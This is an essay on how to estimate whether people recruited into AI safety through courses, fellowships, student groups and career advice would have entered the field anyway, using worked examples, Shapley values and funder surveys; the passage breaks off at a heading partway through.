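# Would They Have Come Anyway? Estimating the Counterfactual Impact of Recruitment into AI Safety

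## What it means to ask whether a recruit would have come anyway

*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses "AI safety" broadly to mean any work on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, including technical research and non-technical work such as policy. Field-building, also called capacity-building, tries to bring more people into this work through courses, fellowships, student groups and advice services. As with scholarships and job-training schemes, it is hard to tell how well this recruitment works, because many of the people it reaches already wanted to do the work and some would have ended up doing it without help. The counterfactual impact of recruitment is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it.

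Adam Kaufman works at Redwood Research, a technical AI safety organisation. He knew from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening if someone built it, but assumed that nobody would in his lifetime. At university he joined an introductory reading group run by the Harvard AI Safety Team, a student club. At a club retreat, he talked to Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive. He then applied to MATS, a research fellowship, and spent it at Redwood. He took time off from his degree and has worked at Redwood since. The story comes from *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) by Asya Bergal, who makes grants for this kind of work at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

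The reading group, the retreat and the fellowship can each truthfully report a success, though the field has gained one person at most. Kaufman calls the club "fairly counterfactual", thinks the talk with Shlegeris probably got him his present job, and says he would not have taken it without the chance to intern at Redwood. He may be right about all three, since an outcome can have several necessary causes, but adding up the successes would count one career three times. Such overlap is common. *Where do AI safety fellows go*, an analysis of 647 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, found that 139 of the fellows (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and that count excludes most student clubs and introductory courses.

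### The routes in, and who pays for them

By the estimates that 80,000 Hours uses, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. They came by half a dozen routes, and most combined several.

Recruitment often begins with reading. Somebody gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015; he now runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Readers can then meet others through student groups and follow a syllabus in introductory courses. The best-known course provider, BlueDot Impact, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021. Career advisers work with people one to one. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, was fairly sure he would go into finance when he had a call with 80,000 Hours in his second year at Cambridge. The adviser persuaded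 him to stop demanding certainty and introduced him to people working in the field. Nanda told Bergal that he already knew some of them and had only needed a push to write to them himself.

Research fellowships come later and cost more. They pair a newcomer with an experienced mentor for a few months of real research. MATS offered $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel, for its ten-week programme in autumn 2026. AI companies also run fellowships, and more than 200 people have been through Anthropic's since early 2025. In direct hiring, an organisation advertises a post and someone from a university or a software company applies without going through any of these programmes first.

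Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work. Its capacity-building team of 11 gave away over $150 million in 2025, according to Bergal. That is more than $100,000 for each person then working full time in the field, if the figure of about a thousand people is right. The amount spent per recruit was lower, because the team also covers other global catastrophic risks, and Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* defines capacity-building broadly enough to include support for people already in the field and contributions to public debate.

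Coefficient's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, although Tuna told Stanford PACS, a centre for the study of philanthropy, that the organisation had also directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, across all its causes. Single grants have become large. In 2026 Kairos, which supports university groups and runs a remote research-mentoring programme called SPAR, announced $50 million from Coefficient for two years. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund alongside Coefficient as backers of FAR.AI, which does both research and field-building.

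### Counterfactual, baseline, selection effect

A counterfactual is what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a neighbour drives a commuter to the station, where she catches the 8.15. Without the lift, she would have taken the bus and caught the same train, so the lift had no counterfactual impact on her arrival at work. Nobody can observe the morning on which she took the bus instead, so evaluators have to find a substitute for it. The UK government's official evaluation guidance, *Test and Learn*, describes the usual substitute, a group of people or a period of time that the policy did not affect.

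The baseline is the chance that a person would have entered AI safety without the programme under assessment, and when. If nine in ten patients recover from a cold within ten days of starting a cough syrup, that is not yet evidence that the syrup works, because about nine in ten would have recovered in that time anyway. Estimating the baseline means imagining the world without that one programme but with everything else still in place, including all the other programmes. If MATS had not existed, Kaufman would still have had the Harvard club and an acquaintance at Redwood, so his baseline with respect to MATS is higher than his baseline with respect to all recruitment taken together.

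A selection effect arises when participants do well because of who they were at the start. A choir that holds auditions sings well at its first rehearsal, before the conductor has taught anything. Fellowships also choose among applicants, who have already selected themselves by deciding to apply. Advice from employers strengthens the effect. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 people running top AI safety organisations gave their views on how job hunters should build their skills. They mentioned BlueDot's courses most often, followed by the Talos Fellowship (for European policy careers) and MATS. A determined person who asks how to get a job in the field will hear these names and sign up. The programmes then fill with determined people, many of whom would have found another way into the field.

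### Two questions about every placement

When an alumnus of a programme takes a job at a safety organisation, the programme's contribution depends on whether the person would have entered the field without it and whether someone equally good would otherwise have filled the job. An evaluator can get a firm answer to one of these questions and still know little about how much the programme added, as the four combinations of answers show.

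| | Nobody equally good would have filled the post | Someone equally good would have filled the post |
|---|---|---|
| **The person would not have entered** | Full addition: the field has one more capable person, doing work that would have gone undone or gone worse | The person's career changes, but the work in this post does not; any gain depends on what the displaced candidate does instead |
| **The person would have entered anyway** | The field needed this person and would have had them regardless; the programme adds at most some time or skill | No addition from the placement, apart from any time or skill |

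Only the top left cell, where the answer to both questions is "no", is a full addition. In practice, both answers are matters of degree. Let *p* be the chance that the person would have come anyway, and *r* the share of the work's value that the next-best candidate would have supplied. If we ignore time saved and assume that the displaced candidate does nothing useful for the field elsewhere, the expected addition from one placement is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) of a career. If *p* and *r* are both one half, a placement is worth a quarter of what the programme's annual report would suggest.

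Averages can mislead here because *p* and *r* are unlikely to be independent. Suppose a programme has ten alumni in ten jobs. Five are irreplaceable but were certain to enter the field anyway. The other five entered because of the programme, but took posts that had equally good applicants waiting. Both *p* and *r* average one half, so applying the formula to the averages gives two and a half extra careers, when the true number is zero. There is some reason to fear a milder version of this pattern, since the ablest and keenest people are hard to replace and also have the best chance of getting in unaided.

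Recruits who would have come anyway would often have come later. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient, told Bergal that he would probably have found his way into the work eventually, but a career grant and a fellowship at GovAI, a policy research centre, made him useful much sooner. Earlier entry of this kind is different from the extra entry of someone who would never have come, but it can still be worth a good deal.

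The question of who else would have filled the post gets far less attention. Kaufman has given his own account of the club and the fellowship, but only Redwood could say whom it would have hired in his place.

### Two readings of a high placement rate

MATS told applicants for its summer 2026 programme that about 80% of its alumni (446 fellows over four years) now work directly in AI safety or security. *Where do AI safety fellows go* reports roughly the same share across nine fellowships as a preliminary result. Its data cover only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it.

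On the favourable reading, figures like these show that the programmes work. Plenty of able people worry about AI but do nothing because they lack a mentor, a few months' income or anyone who takes them seriously, and the programmes supply these things. The effect on each person need not be large. Nearly 1,000 of the people BlueDot has reached now have full-time roles in the field, and 80,000 Hours argues that if the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to join, the result equals nearly 100 careers, from a staff of seven. On the same arithmetic, some 900 of the 1,000 might have come anyway. The 10% is an illustration, since nobody has measured it, and 80,000 Hours itself recruits people into the field.

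On a sceptical reading, programmes mostly pick people who were already on their way into the field. Selectors look for ability and commitment, which get people into a field with or without a fellowship. If a fellowship admitted only people with an 80% chance of entering, about 80% would enter even if it taught them nothing. BlueDot's figures raise a different doubt, because its nearly 1,000 alumni in full-time roles are close in number to the entire field as of 2025. The two counts must differ in date and in what they include, but they suggest that most entrants now take an introductory course along the way, whether or not it is why they entered.

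BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* is unusual in reporting what alumni were doing and planning before the course. The organisers offered places to 342 people that year. They judged from the application forms that 18 of these people were already working on AI safety, and about two years later they found 123 doing so more or less full time. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to enter the field and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 had intended a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be working in AI safety without the course.

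The true number could be higher or lower than 20. Some of the 85 might have wanted to get in and failed, and a friend or a news story could have recruited some of the 20 within the two years. But the difference between 123 placements and about 20 likely extra entrants, by the organisers' own accounting, is large enough to show why the two camps can disagree about the same alumni list.

Kairos counts around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. It credits itself with a large fraction of them, partly because many had dealt with no other programme. That makes Kairos the likely route by which they came, but they might have found another route without it. A comparison with similar people who did not take part would help show whether they would have, but an audit of 17 talent programmes found none that had published such a comparison.

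### Who needs the answer

Funders need an estimate of counterfactual impact to compare recruitment with research, and one kind of recruitment with another. The 2022 BlueDot course cost roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total. That is about £1,200 for each alumnus now in the field, and £7,500 for each of the 20 who had no plans to enter it. Even the higher figure is low compared with a year's salary, so someone who doubts the placement rates could still think the course is good value. For a residential fellowship with stipends, a much smaller error in the estimate could change whether the programme is worth funding.

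The answer affects whom programme staff should admit. If funders reward a high placement rate, it is safest to admit applicants who are nearly certain to enter the field. A programme trying to increase the number of people who enter the field would give some of those places to good applicants who might otherwise go into finance, and its placement rate would probably fall.

Some people are choosing between recruiting and doing the research themselves. Bergal thinks that many of the marginal hires at the larger safety organisations would do more good by founding or joining capacity-building projects. The simplest argument for this is that if you spend a little time getting an equally talented friend into the field for life, you have almost doubled your own contribution. Bergal says that this depends on how good your own direct work would have been and how easily you can win over people of similar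 talent. It also depends on how replaceable the friend is. If there is an even chance that the friend would have come anyway, and the next-best candidate is half as good, recruiting the friend adds a quarter of a career on average. The researcher may be replaceable too. If an equally good applicant was waiting for the researcher's own post, the field loses very little when the researcher leaves to recruit.

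## Deciding what to measure: extra entry, earlier entry and shared credit

BlueDot's estimate that its 2022 course brought in about 20 people who would not otherwise have come is a count of heads. Someone who leaves after six months counts for as much as someone who stays for 30 years, and the 85 who already planned to enter count for nothing, even if the course got them in sooner. Researcher-years are a better unit. One researcher-year is one person working full time in the field for one year. A programme's impact on a participant is the number of researcher-years to expect from that person with the programme, minus the number to expect without it:

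impact = Σ [*c*₁(*t*) × *v*₁(*t*) − *c*₀(*t*) × *v*₀(*t*)]

Here *t* is the year, counting from the start of the programme, and Σ means adding up the bracket over all years. *c*₁(*t*) is the chance that the person works in the field in year *t* after taking part, and *v*₁(*t*) is the value of that year's work if they do, with an ordinary researcher-year worth 1. *c*₀(*t*) and *v*₀(*t*) are the same chance and value without the programme, so the baseline is a series of chances, one for each year.

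The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, commissioned a model that does this subtraction with a more detailed *v*. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines the model's unit as a year of work by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning community, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models hard to fool with doctored inputs). A year counts for more if the researcher is more able, and for less if the topic is less relevant or the work happens further in the future.

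### Ten years of one career

Suppose a graduate who does a fellowship has an 80% chance of entering the field at once and staying for ten years. Without the fellowship, she has a 50% chance of entering, and would start in year three and work until the end of year ten. If each year's work counts as 1, the field can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 researcher-years from her with the fellowship and 0.5 × 8 = 4 without it. The fellowship adds 4 researcher-years, half of what a reader of the alumni page would credit to it.

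In years three to ten, the fellowship raises her chance of being in the field from 50% to 80%, which adds 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 researcher-years of extra entry. In the first two years, she would not have been in the field without the fellowship, so it adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 researcher-years of earlier entry.

This split is by calendar year, so the 1.6 includes the first years of careers that would never have happened without the fellowship. Splitting by person instead gives 3 researcher-years from people who would never have entered (0.3 × 10) and 1 from people who would have entered later (0.5 × 2), assuming the fellowship deters nobody. The total is 4 either way. The calendar split is more convenient when early years are worth more than later ones, or when only the first four years count, because the evaluator can reweight each year without working out who would have been in the field that year.

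### What a placement rate leaves out

A programme can have a large impact without changing whether or when anyone enters the field. If the graduate were certain to start immediately without the fellowship, but its good mentoring made each year of her work worth 1.25 years instead of 1, the fellowship would add 2.5 researcher-years over the decade.

A change of role can matter even more. The Center for AI Safety's model counts a professor as ten research scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of a research scientist. The weights are guesses, but anyone who accepts them should care a great deal about which job a recruit takes. Rachel Weinberg took a semester off university to study AI safety and decided that she did not want to do research. Someone who counted only research jobs would have recorded that semester as a failure, even though she went on to found The Curve, a conference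 that brings together people who disagree about AI.

New organisations are even harder to include in a tally. Marius Hobbhahn was already doing safety research on a grant, alongside his PhD, before he went to MATS, so MATS can claim little or no extra entry for him. But he told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he had time to work out a research agenda and found his first colleagues. If he is right, MATS's impact includes all of Apollo's work, minus whatever he and his staff would have done elsewhere.

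80,000 Hours once tried to measure such effects by counting "significant plan changes". Its *New definition of a significant plan change* includes anyone who reported that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. This covers moves within the field as well as into it. The total value is the count multiplied by the value of an average change, but 80,000 Hours assessed that average value, and what other groups would have caused anyway, only every year or two.

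All of these raise the estimate, but what the recruit gives up usually lowers it. In the ten-year example, the graduate's expected time outside the field falls from six years to two, so she gives up four years of other work. If she would have worked in public health, and the evaluator values a year of that at a quarter of a researcher-year, the gain falls from 4 researcher-years to 3. If she would have been building more capable AI, and the evaluator thinks a year of that does harm worth a quarter of a researcher-year, the gain rises to 5.

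A programme can also do harm by training people who then go to work on capabilities. In the discussion under *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a commenter from MATS says it has eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. At that ratio, the harm would cancel out the good only if a capabilities researcher did eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. The commenter thinks it would take something like 100 capabilities researchers to cancel out one safety researcher, though 10 "isn't crazy". Neither count is limited to people whose careers the programme changed, and some of the alumni now in capabilities were probably heading there already.

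Another commenter makes a much bigger criticism, that the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic came, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to build concern about AI risk. If those companies count, the commenter says, capacity-building has probably done more harm than good so far. Bergal replies that anyone who blames capacity-building for the companies must also credit it with the wider movement to prevent catastrophe. That seems fair, but whether the net effect is good or bad is still a matter of judgement. The question is much narrower for a single fellowship today, since the companies already exist.

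### When two programmes claim the same recruit

If the club, the conversation and the fellowship were each necessary to Kaufman's career, the counterfactual impact of each is the whole career. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* explains why this is not a paradox. An evaluator estimates the club's impact by imagining a world without the club but with the fellowship still running, and the joint impact of the club and the fellowship by imagining a world with neither. Because the imagined worlds differ, the separate impacts need not add up to the joint impact.

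The sum of counterfactual impacts can also be too low. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. Each would have invented it without the other, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Likewise, if two fellowships offer a place to someone who needed only one to enter AI safety, the field would lose that person only if both fellowships closed.

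Counting the same impact more than once matters most when funders use the claims to decide where to give. In *Triple counting impact in EA*, Joey Savoie (2018) imagines four organisations that each spend $500 on the same donor, who then gives $1,000. Each reports a return of two to one, but together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. If all four were necessary and three were certain to go ahead, a funder should pay for the fourth, because that $500 would bring in $1,000, but a funder paying for all four would spend more than the donor gives. Coefficient Giving is often in the second position because it supports student groups, workshops and fellowships that the same people take part in.

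How often all the programmes are necessary is a separate question. In a comment on Savoie's essay, 80,000 Hours said that it rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a change of plan, and most often assumed that the person would have made the same move 0.5 to 4 years later. If every organisation did this, their claims would seldom add up to more than 100% of the impact. Another commenter, who had assessed policy groups for a donors' organisation, found that when asked how much credit they deserved, the groups gave answers like "40%", which nobody could interpret. The commenter found it more useful to ask when the policy would have changed without them.

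### Splitting the credit

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint result into shares that always add up to the total. Each party's share is the average, over every possible order of arrival, of how much it adds to what the parties before it could achieve. Two programmes each get half the credit for a career if both were necessary, because the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds the whole career. They also get half each if either was enough, because then the first to arrive adds the whole career and the second adds nothing.

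| | Loss if one programme closes | Loss if both close | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both were necessary** | The whole career | The whole career | Half |
| **Either was enough** | Nothing | The whole career | Half |

Sempere favours Shapley values partly because they are the only rule under which the shares sum to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, someone who never makes a difference gets nothing, and nobody gains by arriving late. Sempere also argues that they help people coordinate. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. One project costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, and two others cost $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If Alice and Bob both fund the large project, each can claim all 15 units, since the project needs both of them. If they fund one small project each, each can claim only 10 units, though the total good rises from 15 units to 20. Each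 person's Shapley share is 7.5 units for the large project and 10 for a small one, so they will choose the small projects if they maximise their Shapley shares.

Derek Parfit had argued against a simpler version of this idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called it the share-of-the-total view, on which each person who helps produce a benefit counts as producing an equal part of it. In one of his cases, which Carter retells in *Dilemmas*, a hundred miners are trapped by rising water, and four people can work the lift that will save them. Suppose you could be one of the four, but if you go elsewhere and save ten other people, a fifth person will take your place. The share-of-the-total view favors joining, because your share would be 25 lives rather than ten. But the miners will be saved either way, so if you join, ten more people die. A fellowship is in much the same position when it competes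 for students whom other fellowships would have brought in anyway.

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) quotes Parfit's second case, in which there is no fifth person and you could save 50 people elsewhere. If you choose by comparing those 50 with your share of 25, you leave, and the hundred miners drown.

A Shapley calculation is more refined than an equal split, but it can go wrong in the same way. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the large project. Alice can either complete that project, which would produce 15 units of benefit, or fund a small one that would produce 10. If she counts only her Shapley share of the large project, 7.5 units, she will choose the small one, and the world will be 5 units worse off. The philosopher Toby Ord proposes using Shapley values only while the other people's decisions are still open. Once Bob has paid, Alice is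 the only party left, and her Shapley value is the same as her ordinary counterfactual value.

The coordination problem doesn't require Shapley values either. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* argues that the ordinary counterfactual gives the right answer as long as it includes how other people would respond. If Alice's refusal to back the large project would send Bob to a small one as well, then refusing is worth 20 units to her and joining is worth 15. I find no flaw in the logic, but the result depends heavily on Alice guessing correctly what Bob would do.

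The shares also depend on who counts as a party. If the recruit counts as one, each programme's share falls from a half to a third where both were necessary, and to a sixth where either was enough. Sempere acknowledges this problem with an invented example in which a charity's cost per vaccination rises from $0.40 to $2.20 when the government it works with counts as ten agencies instead of one. The method also needs a lot of information. With ten programmes there are 1,024 combinations, and the evaluator has to estimate how many people would have entered under each. Evaluators of AI safety recruitment have less information than evaluators of aid, and Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, think that even evaluators of aid never have enough to use Shapley values, though they accept them in principle.

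A funder deciding whether to renew one grant needs an estimate of that programme's counterfactual impact, based on a best guess at what the other programmes would do if it closed. A funder paying for a whole set of programmes needs an estimate of their joint impact to compare with their joint cost. Shapley values are useful for dividing a prize among organisations, or for publishing figures that readers can add up without double-counting.

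### The average participant and the next one

An example from the comments on David Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* applies easily to recruitment. Three programmes pursue the same promising student. Each costs 2 units and has an independent 50% chance of recruiting her, and her career is worth 8. With all three running, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%, so the expected benefit is 7 units for a cost of 6. Two programmes would have produced 6 units for a cost of 4, so the third adds 1 unit and costs 2. Yet each programme looks worthwhile when judged by the average benefit or by its Shapley share, both of which are 2.33 units. Manheim had defended Shapley values as the right way to handle cooperation. In the same discussion, he conceded that they were the wrong tool, but he still held that funders who think only of their own counterfactual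 impact cooperate too little.

The average effect of a programme is its total impact divided by the number of participants. The marginal effect is what changes when it admits one more person, which staff need to know when deciding how many places to offer. The marginal effect can be larger or smaller than the average. Suppose the keenest applicant to a fellowship has a 95% chance of entering the field with it and 90% without, while the last person admitted has a 50% chance with it and 20% without. The fellowship raises the first person's chance by 5 percentage points and the last person's by 30. But the last person may do less valuable work. The Center for AI Safety's model assumes that average ability falls as a programme takes more students.

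If a fellowship has a fixed number of places, admitting one applicant means turning another away. The effect of the choice is the difference between what the fellowship would do for each of them, so an applicant who would gain a lot is still the wrong choice if the person she displaces would gain more.

In the same model, a student group at a top university costs $350,000, of which $68,000 is fixed regardless of how many students it reaches. Adding a student therefore costs less than the average, so expansion can be worth paying for even when the group as a whole looks expensive. Past averages are also a poor guide when it takes several people to get any result. Côté and Steuwer describe a farmer with a rock that takes two people to lift. The first worker achieves nothing alone, and a farmer who judged by that result would never hire the second. Similarly, if it takes two organisers to run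 a reading group and a retreat, a new student group with only one may look just as unpromising in its first year.

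## Asking people in the field what influenced them

A funder that wants to know whether the student groups and fellowships it supports change people's careers can start by asking people who already work in the field how they got there. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, did this in autumn 2020. Eli Rose and Claire Zabel, who worked on its community-building grants, sent a questionnaire to 242 people, and 217 filled it in. Rose guesses that the typical respondent spent three hours on it. Each respondent could take $200 or send the money to a charity.

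Rose and Zabel asked well-connected advisers in AI safety, biosecurity and related fields to name people who had come to notice since mid-2017 and whose careers looked likely to do an unusual amount of good. As a rough test, Open Philanthropy asked the advisers whether they would give up a one-off donation of $150,000 to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person in the field. Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, reported that 39% of respondents held a doctorate or were working towards one, and that 61% had studied at one of 15 leading universities. Some respondents worked on biosecurity or community-building, so the results concern recruitment into work on global catastrophic risks in general, including AI safety.

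For the main question, respondents listed as many factors as they could that had raised their expected positive impact on the world above the "default outcome" for their peers, meaning people of similar ability and background, such as siblings or school friends. They then picked the four that had mattered most.

Respondents gave 867 answers, ranging from "medical school" to "my mom". Open Philanthropy found that about 38% of these were a particular person, organisation, piece of writing or discussion group. Nearly all of that 38% had some link to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources) or neighbouring communities. Including vaguer answers, such as "conversations with EAs", brings the share with such a link to between 45% and 50%. The rest were things like a supportive family or an open mind.

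### Four scores for the same influence

Later in the questionnaire, respondents saw a list of 34 organisations, bodies of writing and meeting places, and rated how much each had helped or hindered them. Rose could then score every item in four ways.

| Metric | What counts towards it | Did respondents see the list first? |
|---|---|---|
| **Top factor listings** | Being one of the four factors a respondent picked as most important | No |
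| **Mentions** | Any appearance in the respondent's free-text answers about factors | No |
| **Impact points** | The respondent's rating of each item on the list | Yes |
| **Top influence listings** | Being one of the three items on the list that helped the respondent most | Yes |

For impact points, "slightly helped" was worth +1, "helped" +3 and "helped a lot" +10, with matching negative values for hindrance. Each respondent could choose "helped a lot" at most three times. An item's score is its share of all the points respondents gave, so a book that slightly helped ten people scores the same as a workshop that helped one person a lot. That ten-to-one ratio is a guess, and someone who thinks a few big effects matter most could reasonably set it at 50 to one. Rose also calculated a version of each metric that gave more weight to respondents whose careers Open Philanthropy's advisers thought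 more valuable.

The answers changed a lot once people had seen the list. Open Philanthropy itself ranked 1st or 2nd on the two metrics that used the list, and 13th or 15th on the two that did not. Local effective altruism groups fell from 1st or joint 1st when people answered from memory to 4th or 7th when they saw the list.

Rose suspects that people asked "did this organisation help you?" sometimes answer an easier question, "do I like this organisation?" But a list can also remind people of help they had forgotten, so the unprompted answers aren't necessarily better. Rose advises readers mostly to ignore Open Philanthropy's own rank. Respondents may have been giving it credit for grants to other items on the list, and they knew that it could see who had written what.

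Rose also checked 50 respondents' answers in detail. About 20% of them had named an organisation, work or discussion group among their four top factors, then picked a different one instead when choosing from the list. This would hardly ever happen if people had a settled view of what had shaped their careers. Rose recommends giving the four metrics about equal weight and treating the results with some suspicion, because they depend on how the questions are asked.

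Rose puts seven influences in the top group on most of the metrics: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), local and university groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. When Rose counted individuals alongside the other categories, direct contact with particular people received roughly 30% of the credit, compared with 40% for organisations.

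Before the survey, Rose and Zabel thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts did more than 100 times as much as the others. In the results, the best items on the list had about 40 times the impact points of the worst, and none had more than 10% of the total. They concluded that impact is spread more evenly than they had thought. I would not rely heavily on this conclusion, because the method makes extreme ratios difficult to detect. No respondent could give an item more than 10 points, and if we just count how many of the 217 respondents named each item, no item could have more than about 109 times the count of one that two people named.

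### The 2023 survey and the EA Survey

Bergal's team repeated the exercise in 2023 and published some of the results in 2026. The 329 respondents included staff at AI companies and at the main safety and policy organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. They again named their top four influences without seeing a list. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups were named most often (25% of respondents), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and the effective altruism movement's conferences, EA Global and EAGx (12%). Yudkowsky's writing followed at 11%.

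Only six people named MATS, and five named the online version of the introductory course that BlueDot runs. These counts are weak evidence about either programme today, because most of the influences in the 2023 answers date from 2020 to 2022, when both were new or small. The 2020 answers have a similar lag, with most influences dating from 2015 to 2018. Surveys of this kind always describe an earlier state of the field, because recruits take a few years to become well enough known for a funder to send them a questionnaire.

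The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, which is open to anyone in the effective altruism movement and gets far more answers. It lists things that might have helped people get involved and lets them tick as many as they like. In *EA Survey 2020*, about half ticked 80,000 Hours. In 2024, 59% did, while 45% ticked personal contact with people in the movement and 34% ticked GiveWell, which recommends charities. The average respondent ticked between three and four things. This partly explains how 80,000 Hours could be important to 59% of people in one survey and a top-four influence on 20% in another, though the two surveys also reached different people.

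Another reason is that 80,000 Hours sends its own readers to the EA Survey. These readers made up a quarter of respondents in 2020. Leaving them all out lowered the share who called 80,000 Hours important from about 50% to 45%, though it still ranked first. Rethink Priorities regards excluding them all as an extreme over-correction, because people an organisation has helped are more likely to hear about a survey from it.

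The 2024 round also has some evidence on how many people hear of effective altruism without any outreach. The researchers read 1,196 accounts of how people first heard of it. In 31% of them, somebody had been actively promoting it, for example through an advertisement or a talk. In another 24%, the person had come across something the movement had produced, such as a web page that turned up in a search for careers. The other 45% had heard from a friend, read a news story or found it in some other way that involved no outreach.

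That 45% is not the share who would have come anyway, because the friend may have joined through a student group, and someone who first hears of an idea from a newspaper may still need a fellowship before acting on it. The figure also covers routes into effective altruism as a whole, which is concerned with global poverty and farm animals as well as AI. Bergal thinks that people now more often find AI safety without going through effective altruism first.

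### Can recruiters change careers reliably?

Trying to get a talented friend into the field is a good use of time only if you can influence their career. Bergal thinks the survey evidence and many individual conversations show that there are "easy-to-execute interventions that reliably influence people's career trajectories". Bergal takes seriously the possibility that careers depend too much on chance meetings, a partner's job or which professor has a place free for anyone to steer them reliably, but thinks the evidence counts against it.

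The argument is a good one. Most respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least one of their four places to something that a single team of grantmakers was funding, although they could have filled all four with parents, teachers and their own curiosity. University groups and 80,000 Hours did well in both surveys, three years apart. Rose and Zabel drew up their list of 34 influences before anyone answered, and the free-text answers revealed no important influence that they had missed. The closest to a surprise was *Wait But Why*, a popular blog that mattered to just a few people. The funder should not have been able to guess the influences so well if careers were as chaotic as the pessimist fears.

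In Bergal's experience, most people who write or make videos about AI risk will reach few people, but an event or course can have a sizeable effect without being exceptionally good. Bergal tentatively explains this by suggesting that many people read about AI risk online in a detached way, and begin to see it as a possible career when they spend a few days with others at the same stage.

The career stories Bergal collected fit this. Max Nadeau, who now makes grants for technical AI safety at Coefficient, went to a small workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area as a student and met someone there who offered him a teaching job at a machine learning bootcamp. He had expected to stay three days but stayed six weeks, and the job led to an internship at Redwood. Gabriel Wu, now on OpenAI's alignment staff, remembers older students at the Harvard club pressing him to apply for things, which he thinks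 made him much more likely to do so.

All this is strong evidence that recruiters can predictably influence some people. It is much weaker evidence that the recruits would not have come anyway, because keen people who needed no help would name the same groups and conferences when a funder asked. Nadeau had decided at school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime and that it was important for it to go well. He describes the workshop as "a major acceleration", which sounds as if it led him to enter the field earlier than he otherwise would have.

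Neel Nanda's story is harder for the sceptic to explain away. He nearly accepted a full-time job at Jane Street, a trading firm, but chose a year of AI safety internships instead. The job offer shows what else he could have done, without relying on his memory of how he felt. However, Bergal chose the stories and says they are to some extent cherry-picked.

### Why an influence is not a counterfactual

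The "default outcome" question comes closest to asking for a counterfactual, among the questions in these two surveys whose results are public, but it uses the wrong baseline. It asks respondents to compare themselves with peers who, Rose and Zabel told them, need not share their altruistic inclinations. The difference between respondent and peer therefore includes the traits that lead people to join university groups, and Rose and Zabel acknowledged in the question that this made the comparison crude. For example, a woman who has worried about AI since she was 14, and whose brother is an accountant, can truthfully list her university group as something that set her apart from him. To learn what the group added, we would have to compare her with herself at a university that had no group, and she might have applied to MATS from there.

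Some respondents could have found the field by more than one route. Open Philanthropy counted 13 respondents, out of 217, who described independently finding two of the relevant communities, such as the LessWrong forum and GiveWell, and only later learning that they were connected. Respondents weren't asked about this, so the true number is probably much higher. If these people had missed one community, they would at least have heard about the ideas through the other. Others seem to have depended more on luck. A friend, relative or other personal contact played a part in the first encounter for 79 of the 217.

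#### The people nobody asked

Rose describes the 2020 results as data about success stories, because they include hardly anyone who set out to do this work and then gave up. Suppose a survey of 100 people in the field finds that 60 belonged to a student group, and that these 100 came from 400 promising students who had considered the field. The 100 people surveyed would give the same answers whether 240 or 120 of the 400 had joined a group. If 240 had joined, 25% of members entered the field (60 of 240) and so did 25% of non-members (40 of 160), which gives no sign that the groups helped. If 120 had joined, 50% of members entered (60 of 120), compared with 14% of non-members (40 of 280).

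For its 2020 annual review, CEA, which funds local groups, surveyed 145 members of groups that had received 10 of its major grants in 2019. It judged that 86 of them had taken significant action based on a good understanding of effective altruism. It estimated that the group's counterfactual impact was weak in 64 of these cases, moderate in 19 and strong in three. Local groups were the influence listed most often in Rose's survey, yet by CEA's estimate they had a strong effect on about one member in 50. Both findings can be right, because groups reach a great many students, and a small fraction of them can still make up a good part of a small field.

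The choice of respondents also biases the results. Advisers could only recommend people they had heard of, and some advisers worked for organisations on the list. Bergal's team found part of its 2023 sample through organisations that do capacity-building. A machine learning researcher who moved into AI safety from an ordinary university department, without attending a conference or doing a fellowship, was less likely to receive either survey. That alone would raise the 60%, and nobody outside the funder can work out by how much.

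#### Memory, and who is asking

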